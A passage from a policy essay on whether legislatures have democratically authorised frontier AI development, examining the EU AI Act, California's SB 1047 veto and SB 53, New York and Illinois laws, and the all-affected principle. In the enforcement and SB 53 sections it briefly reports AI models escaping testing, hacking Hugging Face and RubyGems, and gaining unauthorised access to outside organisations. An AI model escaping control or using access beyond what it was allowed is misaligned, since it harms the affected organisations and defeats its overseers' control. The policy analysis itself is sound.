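The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. According to European Sources Online, a library database, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, and their negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. MEPs approved the result on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council agreed on 21 May, and the act came into force on 1 August. MEPs faced voters in the European election of June 2024, less than three months after approving the act.

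The Commission's proposal sorted AI by use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict rules for others, such as screening job applicants. It hardly touched on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Sorting by use doesn't suit a model like GPT-4, because the company that trains it can't know everything its customers will do with it. OpenAI released ChatGPT only six days before the Council settled its position. The Parliament had more time to react, and by June 2023 it had added duties for the makers of general-purpose models to its version.

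That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to remove the binding duties, proposing in a joint paper that developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two start-ups that hoped to compete with OpenAI, had lobbied against strict rules. One of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until the year before. The Parliament's negotiators held out for binding duties in talks whose last round took 37 hours (Agence Europe, 2024). The compromise gives developers light duties for every general-purpose model and heavier ones for the most capable models.

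Politicians seriously debated how much to demand of frontier model developers, and they knew which companies this concerned. But none of the three institutions proposed to stop anyone from training larger models.

### What the act permits

The legislators who passed the *EU AI Act* (2024) clearly wanted Europeans to use AI. The first two aims in Article 1 are to improve the EU's internal market and to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The others are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and to support innovation.

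The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Under the European Union's *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024), a model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A company can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. Stop AI proposes to ban models above the same threshold, while EU legislators wanted to supervise them. The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 both use a threshold of 10^26.

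Articles 52 to 55 require the maker of such a model to:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will;
- evaluate the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

The company must also meet the act's requirements for all general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of the training data. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

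Suppose OpenAI plans to train a model using 5 × 10^25 operations and sell it in Europe. It must notify the Commission as soon as it knows the model will cross the threshold, which may be months before training ends. OpenAI itself tests the model and decides whether its precautions are good enough, and it can then release the model without waiting for the Commission's approval. The Commission can later disagree and order changes or a recall. American drug companies faced stricter rules in 1938, when they had to submit an application and give the government time to object.

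This is conditional permission to sell the most capable models, and it may amount to a right. EU legislators give their reasons for an act in introductory paragraphs called recitals. In the first recital of this act, they wrote that it prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the act authorises the restriction. If Poland banned a chatbot that met all the EU's conditions, its maker would have a good chance of defeating the ban in court.

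Premise 1 is therefore close to true for sales within Europe. Accountable people decided a stated question, their decision binds the companies, and they can change it. But MEPs who wanted to halt frontier AI could not do so by voting against the act, because defeating it would have left companies free to sell their models with no special duties.

### Whether the act covers building

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. In recital 25, the legislators explained that they wanted to respect the freedom of science and not undermine research and development. In *Scope and objectives*, the European Commission tells the public that the act does not cover research and development before release.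 Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, concludes that this exclusion covers the main stages of training, from planning and pre-training to the later techniques that improve a model.

However, Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Asked about models still in testing, the Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps them show that they comply, promise to "only proceed with the development" of a model if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

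The two positions are compatible if the duties depend on selling in Europe. Suppose two companies train the same model. The first plans to sell it in Europe, so it has to notify the Commission and manage the risks during training. The second plans to sell it only in America and Asia, so it has neither duty. Meta made a choice like the second company's in 2024. Blaming unpredictable regulation, it withheld from the EU new Llama models that could read images, but it still trained them and released them elsewhere.

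Models that a company uses only internally are harder to classify. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did, and labs increasingly use their newest models to help build the next ones. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the act probably covers many of these models. His best evidence is recital 97, under which a model counts as being on the market if the company builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The legislators added that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations", but excluded models used solely for research before they reach the market. Pistillo thinks the exception for science is narrow, because a company improving its products is not doing purely scientific research, but he still calls the question open. The act also defines putting a system into service as supplying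 it for use "in the Union", so a model used only by engineers in San Francisco might fall outside the definition.

A critic of the protesters could cite the exclusions themselves. Congress has passed no law on training, whereas Europe's legislators discussed development and deliberately left most of it unregulated. That is closer to von Wright's idea of an authority tolerating an act than anything in American law. A protester who chained the doors of Mistral's data centre in France would be obstructing something that elected legislators had chosen not to restrict. But they made that choice to protect research in general, from university projects to frontier models, and did not decide that the models should become ever more capable.

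### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, could not penalise companies under these rules until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk, impose fines, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. But Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff.

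The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and companies with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Dozens of companies received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic soon had more to explain, because OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face in July and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report that both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, which it found insufficient, and that it then sent formal requests. OpenAI had also not filed a compulsory report about a May incident in which its models escaped from testing and reached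 RubyGems, a software distribution service.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out that these cases test the exclusion for development. The companies were testing models, and Article 2(8) excludes such testing if the models are not yet on the market, unless it is "testing in real world conditions". A model that hacks another company is acting in the real world, but the act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the hack. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the act is product legislation, built around when something reaches the market, and that experts disagree on how the office's powers apply before then. Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who negotiated the act, believes the office has the powers it needs but lacks the staff and political backing to use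 them.

By late November the Commission had questioned both companies again, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Three campaign groups, with two MEPs and several researchers, urged European leaders to go further and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal talks with companies as its first choice of tool. For now, the act binds frontier companies mainly by making them answer questions, which the White House Accord cannot do. Nobody in Brussels has used the act to stop a model.

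### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU revised the act within two years. The Parliament and the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI on 8 July 2026, and the new law mostly gives companies more time and less paperwork. Many of the rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and that complying had taken companies more effort than expected. The legislators also softened a duty to train staff in using AI and, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, gave the AI Office new enforcement powers.

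The omnibus also added two bans on selling AI systems, one for those meant to make sexual images of real people without their consent and one for those meant to make images of child sexual abuse. Both also cover systems that foreseeably make such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The legislators still distinguished building from selling, writing that the ban should not prevent companies "from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images and video. Legislators who would not restrict the development of image generators even to stop child abuse material are unlikely to have decided, without mentioning it, whether companies should develop superintelligence.

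### How democratic the decision was

The act's most obvious democratic weakness is that a few people negotiated its final text in private. Small teams from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate most important EU laws this way, in meetings called trilogues. The public first saw the full deal in January 2024, when a journalist, Luca Bertuzzi, published a leaked 892-page working document. By March, MEPs could realistically only accept or reject the deal as a whole.

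But members of the European Parliament could have rejected the text. In July 2012, the Parliament voted 478 to 39 to reject the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, a treaty that governments had also negotiated in secret. Coalition partners in national governments also bargain privately, and their laws still count as democratic when a parliament passes them openly.

Lobbying is a bigger problem for anyone who treats the act as evidence of what Europeans wanted. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held about AI in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. The companies mostly wanted lighter duties. If they got their way, the act gives them more freedom than MEPs would otherwise have allowed. They did not get everything, since the binding duties survived opposition from the three most populous member states.

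Critics of the EU also object to the Commission's role, because nobody elects its members directly. It drafts the EU's laws, enforces the AI Act, and can move the 10^25 threshold by itself. Defenders reply that the Parliament confirms the Commission and can dismiss it, and that either the Parliament or the Council can block a change to the threshold. This answers most of the objection, but MEPs cannot formally propose laws. If most of them wanted to ban training above 10^25 operations, they would have to ask the Commission to propose the ban. The omnibus shows that the EU can revise the act quickly when the Commission wants to, but nobody has tested what happens when only the Parliament wants a change.

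### Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom

Japan's parliament passed a law to promote AI research, development and use on 28 May 2025. The law put the prime minister in charge of a new AI headquarters and required the government to write a national plan. Under the law, companies should cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful cases and give advice but cannot issue fines under it. Parliament decided that Japan should encourage AI development, a question Congress has never answered as directly. The law did not authorise any model, since companies were already free to train them.

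South Korea's law is closer to the EU's. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, with 260 of the 264 members present in favour. It had suspended the president from office 12 days earlier and suspended the acting president the next day, so probably few Koreans were following the AI vote. The act took effect in January 2026. As its full name indicates, it is meant both to develop AI and to establish trust in it. It supports research and data centres, and it requires companies with very large models to assess and reduce the risks. The government set the threshold for those duties at 10^26 operations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is negligible for a frontier company, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

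In Britain, the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won 411 of the 650 seats that July with about a third of the vote. Two weeks later, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans, said only that ministers would seek to establish suitable legislation. By the end of 2025 they had not introduced a bill, though they had kept the promise in the same sentence of the manifesto to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Few people can have voted Labour because of its policy on frontier models. But if the election gave the government any mandate on the subject, it was to restrict the companies, and a British critic of the protesters would struggle to argue that the lack of a bill was a democratic decision to let the companies go ahead.

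### Whose decision counts

OpenAI trains its models mainly in the United States, but a translator in Kenya may lose her job to them, and may even die because of them if Stop AI is right. She cannot vote in elections for Congress or the European Parliament. According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

The philosopher Robert Goodin examined this principle in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007). He began with the old puzzle that a democracy cannot choose its first voters by a vote, because someone would have to decide beforehand who could take part. In practice, history and borders determine who votes, and people who share a territory vote together. Goodin thought that interests should count instead, and that sharing a territory is only a rough sign of sharing interests.

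It is hard to work out whose interests a decision affects. Suppose a parliament is about to vote on whether to allow a huge training run, and a Kenyan translator will lose her job only if the run goes ahead. She should have had a vote only if the parliament approves the run, because otherwise the decision doesn't affect her. So nobody can know whether she is entitled to vote until the votes are counted, and the result may depend on whether she votes.

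Goodin concluded that the principle makes sense only if it includes everyone whom the decision might affect. The parliament could also have voted on other questions, so the people those questions might affect have a claim to be included too. This reasoning ultimately gives almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything, which Goodin accepted as the ideal. Where a world electorate isn't possible, he suggested limiting what each country may do to outsiders, or making it compensate those it harms.

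Many philosophers think his argument proves too much. Robert Nozick had already given a well-known counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Four men propose to the same woman. Her choice will change all their lives, but the five of them should not vote on it. Nozick thought people have no claim to a say in a decision that someone else has a right to make. Other philosophers would give a vote only to those who must obey a law, which would exclude the Kenyan translator from American elections however much American AI affects her.

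Nozick's example works because the rejected suitors had no right to the woman's hand. The translator has no right to her customers either, so if she loses only work, her claim may be no better than the suitors'. But she does have a right not to be killed. If a training run carries even a small risk of catastrophe, the people exposed to that risk have a much stronger claim to be heard than people the run only makes poorer.

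Europe's experience supports Goodin's worry about borders. The campaigners who wrote to European leaders in November said that AI systems had escaped their developers' control and attacked European computers. The AI Act mainly protects Europeans from models sold to them, but they may need just as much protection from unreleased models. American companies have the opposite complaint, that Europeans whom Americans never elected can fine them. The Trump administration has criticised the EU's digital rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. However, a company can avoid the AI Act by staying out of the European market, while the translator in Kenya has no similar way to avoid an American training run.

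If everyone at risk must have a say, Congress and the European Parliament could not authorise frontier AI even if both voted unanimously, because together they represent fewer than one in ten of the world's people. The EU has been seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, but Uuk reports that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen expects progress to take time.

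The all-affected principle gives the protesters no mandate either. A Kenyan nurse who gets useful advice from a chatbot has an interest in OpenAI continuing its work, and nobody asked her whether Kaufmyn should block the door. But a critic cannot cite the AI Act as a democratic decision that Kaufmyn overrode. She lives in Berkeley and has no vote in European elections. MEPs decided only the terms on which companies like OpenAI may sell their models to Europeans, and her sit-in did not change those terms.

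## California's veto of SB 1047, its adoption of SB 53, and the states that followed

Kaufmyn can vote in California's elections, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. In August 2024, six months before she sat down in front of OpenAI's doors, both houses of the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have put binding safety duties on frontier AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and a year later signed a milder bill, SB 53. If California ever made the decision Kaufmyn's critics have in mind, it did so through the veto or through SB 53.

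### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, the Democrat who represents San Francisco in the state Senate, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. CalMatters (2024) reported that the bill covered companies that spend $100 million to train a model or $10 million to modify one. Training also had to take more than 10^26 operations, so the bill would have left out GPT-4 and covered only larger models. CalMatters Digital Democracy's *SB 1047* sets out the main duties:

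- Before training a model, the developer had to be able to shut it down fully and promptly. It also had to write a safety protocol, which the attorney general could read in full.
- The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon.
- From 2026 the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year.
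- The developer had to report safety incidents to the attorney general.
- Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to assess whether a customer meant to train such a model.

SB 1047 would not have required developers to get a licence. Each developer would have judged for itself whether a model's risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could have sued if he disagreed.

Wiener had already softened the bill. An earlier version required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury and created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to review the certificates. Legislators removed both provisions in August. They also changed the test for releasing a model from whether it "can" cause critical harm to whether it "will", which would have been harder for the attorney general to prove.

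### The votes and the arithmetic of an override

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May, the Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the amendments 30 to 9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Both chambers approved it by at least three to one, although opposition in the Senate grew over the summer.

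To override a veto, California's legislators need two thirds of all the seats in each house, which is 27 of 40 in the Senate and 54 of 80 in the Assembly. The bill's 30 votes in the Senate were three more than an override needed, and its 48 in the Assembly were six short. Another 15 Assembly members had not voted. Two of them, Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, were away ill, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), while the other 13 had answered the roll call that morning. Nine of the 15 were Democrats. If the bill's supporters had held together and won over six of those nine, they could have overridden Newsom without changing any no votes.

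So an override was arithmetically possible but never likely. California legislators often skip a vote when they oppose a bill and don't want to say so, as some of the nine may have done. The legislature had only 60 days to consider a veto, not counting joint recesses, according to the California State Assembly (2024). Members had gone home on 31 August, and many were campaigning for re-election. The legislature had not overridden any governor since about 1980. Neither house took up the veto, so nobody knows how an override vote would have gone.

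### Who lobbied

A California State Assembly committee analysis lists two technology industry groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, among the bill's opponents. Google and Meta also opposed it. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco, also opposed the bill.

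But the industry was split. Anthropic asked for changes in July, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said California should probably pass it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it too.

After the veto, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), one of the bill's sponsors complained that Newsom had ignored the public. Polls did find majorities in favour of the bill, though the answers depended on how pollsters described it, and a poll does not bind a governor. The lobbying does show that legislators and the governor knew what they were deciding, so they could not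 claim to have overlooked it, as Marjorie Taylor Greene did with the federal moratorium.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it took no account of how people use a model, and would have held large models to strict standards even for trivial tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving.

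Newsom's first two objections are in tension, since one suggests that the bill covered too few models and the other that it asked too much of the ones it covered. Someone who wanted a law based on how dangerous each use is could consistently hold both. But the law he signed a year later also selects models by the amount of computation used to train them, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Either the experts he consulted in between changed his mind, or the threshold had never been his main reason for the veto.

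Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting, and he thought a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He also praised California's AI companies and worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". That worry is a reason to be careful about regulating the companies, but it falls well short of a decision that they should build ever more capable models.

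### Two readings of the veto

A critic of the protesters can read the veto as a democratic decision. Californians re-elected Newsom in 2022 with 59 per cent of the vote, a year after they had voted by a wide margin not to recall him. The state constitution gives the governor the power to reject bills, so his veto was an official act, like a presidential pardon, rather than an expression of personal opinion. He considered a specific bill and explained his decision in public. The legislature could have overridden the veto but did not.

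On the other reading, Newsom stopped the democratic decision. Majorities in both elected chambers, 30 senators and 48 members of the Assembly, had voted to restrict frontier AI developers, and one man's veto kept California's permissive default in place. Like the imaginary US Senate with 59 supporters of a licensing bill, California's legislature wanted a law and failed to get it. Wiener wrote on X that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

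Both readings can be right. The veto legitimately settled whether SB 1047 should become law, but it did not settle whether companies should build frontier AI, because a governor who returns a bill unsigned makes no rule. OpenAI had the same weak permission to train models on 30 September as on 28 September. Newsom had not given it a right to train, and the legislature remained free to pass the same bill again the next year.

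Even if signed, SB 1047 would not have decided whether companies should build frontier AI. A company could have started training as soon as it had a shutdown mechanism and a safety protocol. The 48 Assembly members who voted for the bill wanted companies to build frontier models more carefully, so Stop AI's protesters cannot cite the legislature's votes as support for stopping development.

### From the veto to a narrower law

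On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that experts would help the state develop safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group, called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. It published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on 17 June 2025. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, but Bengio, who had supported it, was among those who reviewed a draft of the report. The report favoured making companies disclose more about their models and safety practices, protecting whistleblowers, collecting reports of incidents and letting outsiders check the companies' claims.

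Three weeks later Wiener rewrote a bill he already had before the legislature. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the changes as increasing transparency for frontier companies and strengthening protection for whistleblowers. He did not try again to make developers liable for releasing unreasonably risky models.

The Assembly passed the final text of SB 53 by 59 to 7 on 12 September 2025, and the Senate passed it by 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. LegiScan's *CA SB53* lists a 37 to 0 Senate vote on 28 May, but that was before the rewrite, when the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster and didn't require companies to publish safety plans.

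Nobody elected Li or her colleagues, but they only gave advice, and elected legislators chose which parts of it to enact. A critic of the whole process might still say that Newsom used the experts to get a bill the industry would accept, and Anthropic did endorse SB 53 before it passed.

### What SB 53 requires

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

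A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks, and how it protects the model from theft. It must also address risks from models that the company uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. It must also publish a report on each new model no later than the model's release.

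SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the same scale of death, injury or damage as the FRONTIER Act, but also requires the model to have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded its developer's or user's control.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition of such an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Unless the damage was catastrophic, the only other clause that could have required OpenAI to report the hack covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and it applies only if the behaviour shows a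 materially higher catastrophic risk. A company whose models attacked another company could therefore argue that it didn't have to report the attack to the state.

SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if they warn their employer or a regulator about a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A company that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, that is 0.01 per cent of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent would be $300 million.

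### Permission with conditions that companies largely write

SB 53 implies, without stating, that companies may train frontier models. Legislators considered frontier AI by name and imposed duties that make sense only if companies keep building it. In their findings, they wrote that AI could bring advances in medicine, wildfire prevention and climate science, but that without careful development, advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They wanted to "balance the technology's benefits and the potential for material risks". They also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for start-ups and researchers who want to build AI.

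The argument that regulating an activity means accepting it is stronger for SB 53, because California's legislators discussed the benefits and dangers of frontier AI itself. SB 53 gives conditional permission to build frontier AI and, unlike the White House Accord, has legal force.

The conditions are unusual, though, because each company largely writes its own. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that it won't use a new model widely inside the company until outsiders have tested whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. If it skips the test, it breaks the law. But it can delete the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53 turns into law what the big companies already claimed to do. That is still a change, because a company could quietly drop a voluntary promise.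 AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

A developer that violates SB 53 pays a fine but can keep training, whereas the owners of the Vogtle reactors could have lost their licence for breaking its terms. Even if a company published an assessment giving its next model a one in ten chance of escaping human control, no official could use SB 53 to forbid the training run.

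The legislators therefore left the hardest questions open: how much risk is too much, whether some models are too dangerous to build, and who should stop a company that goes too far. Their findings suggest that they knew this. They wrote that the law should "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks", and they expected that more legislation might be needed. Presumably they also expected someone to decide how to respond to those alerts.

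### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature at first went further than California's. In June 2025 it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, written by Alex Bores, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendment removed the ban on risky releases. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York into line with California.

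Like Newsom, Hochul got a weaker law than the legislature had first passed. She didn't veto the bill but made the changes a condition of signing it, and the legislature then had to vote for them. Both chambers and the governor therefore agreed to the final RAISE Act, though her power to veto the bill gave her a strong bargaining position.

In May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, with broad support, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law requires large companies to write plans for reducing risks and undergo an independent audit every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Pritzker complained that Congress and the president should have passed something similar but had been "unwilling"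 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

The table compares the four texts.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
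| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation, 30 per cent for repeats | $1 million | $1 million, $3 million for repeats | $3 million for repeats |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic must register with the state by then, and that the Illinois law also starts in 2027. New York does not decide whether a company deserves to be on the list, so registration is not like a licence. Companies must also report serious incidents to the state, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the state's public records law does not cover these reports. California also exempts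 its incident reports, and will instead publish a yearly summary without names. Voters will have to judge whether these laws work from what officials and companies choose to tell them.

Some parts of SB 1047 are coming back. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, after the state Senate had approved its final text by 37 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*). It requires a state agency to designate independent organisations that will assess the risks of new frontier models. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors. Neither law includes the "kill switch" from SB 1047 (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Hochul said that month that New York could require one (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

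### Challenges from Washington and the courts

By early December 2026 no federal statute had overridden any of these laws. The president's order of December 2025 could not cancel them, and the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* expected the preemption clause in the draft Great American AI Act to affect the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois most, but Congress has not passed that draft. SB 53 also lets California allow companies to follow a federal rule on reporting incidents instead of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least as strict.

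None of the three laws appears to have faced a lawsuit so far. The closest case concerns a different California law, which requires companies to disclose what is in their training data. xAI asked a federal court to suspend that law, and the court refused. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to uphold the refusal. If xAI wins on the ground that a state may not force AI companies to speak, developers could try the same argument against SB 53, which mostly requires them to publish and report information.

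Opponents of these laws also object on democratic grounds. Frazier and Thierer argue in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that a few Democratic states should not impose their fears about AI on the whole country. A Texan cannot vote for California's legislature, although its rules shape the models she uses. But she also had no vote when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and she may be just as exposed to the risks San Francisco's companies take. Bores gave a different answer in Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*. He would prefer a federal standard in the long run but thinks the states should step in until Congress solves the problem.

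### What a protester in San Francisco would face now

When Reichstadter chained OpenAI's doors in February 2025, no California law dealt specifically with the dangers of frontier models, and SB 53 was then still a bill about other things. A Californian who did the same today would be obstructing a company that her elected legislature has regulated and, by implication, allowed to continue. To that extent, there is now a democratic decision that did not exist at the time of the blockade. Legislators voted on a published text, their decision binds the companies, and they can change it.

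SB 53 set terms for AI developers. As with the EU's AI Act, legislators could not have stopped anyone from building frontier AI by voting the bill down. Protesters who blocked OpenAI's door for an afternoon would not undo anything the legislature decided, because the company would still have to publish its framework, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

A blockade large enough to shut the company down permanently would be different. The legislature wanted Californians to have the benefits of AI as well as protection from it, and protesters who ended development by force of numbers would defeat that aim. Critics can make this objection to Stop AI more fairly now than in 2025, particularly when the group boasts about what repeated barricades could achieve.

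People can, however, want development to stop without attacking SB 53. On 12 November 2026 a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). If the groups won, they would upset the legislature's balance far more than protesters could by locking a door on a Saturday, but they are putting their request to a court that has the authority to refuse it.

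SB 53 also limits what Kaufmyn can achieve by turning to City Hall, as she plans to. According to the bill tracker LegiPlex, the law overrides local laws regulating frontier developers. San Francisco can still refuse a building permit, but its supervisors cannot write their own rules on how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk unless the state legislature restores that power.

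## What voters themselves have decided

Californians can also make laws without their legislature or governor, by collecting enough signatures to put a proposal on the ballot and then winning the vote. A direct vote is easier to interpret than a veto. Several countries have held direct votes on nuclear power, and in one, voters stopped a finished reactor from opening.

### Nuclear power on the ballot

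Austria's parliament decided unanimously in the 1960s to build a nuclear power station, and work began in April 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna. By 1978 the plant was ready and had cost about 5.2 billion schillings. Opponents had held large demonstrations in 1977, the parties could no longer agree, and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky let the voters decide. On 5 November 1978 they voted on a law that would allow the peaceful use of nuclear power, including the start-up of Zwentendorf. They rejected it by 30,068 votes, 1,606,777 to 1,576,709, on a turnout of 64 per cent.

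Nobody ever switched the reactor on. Less than six weeks later, parliament banned nuclear fission as a source of electricity in Austria.

The vote passes all four tests of a democratic decision. Voters themselves answered a specific question to which they could say no. The plant's owners had to leave a finished reactor idle. Parliament could have repealed the ban later, as some politicians wanted until the Chernobyl accident of 1986. A protester who blocked the building site in 1976 would have obstructed something that parliament had ordered, while an engineer who started the reactor in 1979 would have defied the voters.

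Even this vote was about more than nuclear power. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted no to get rid of him.

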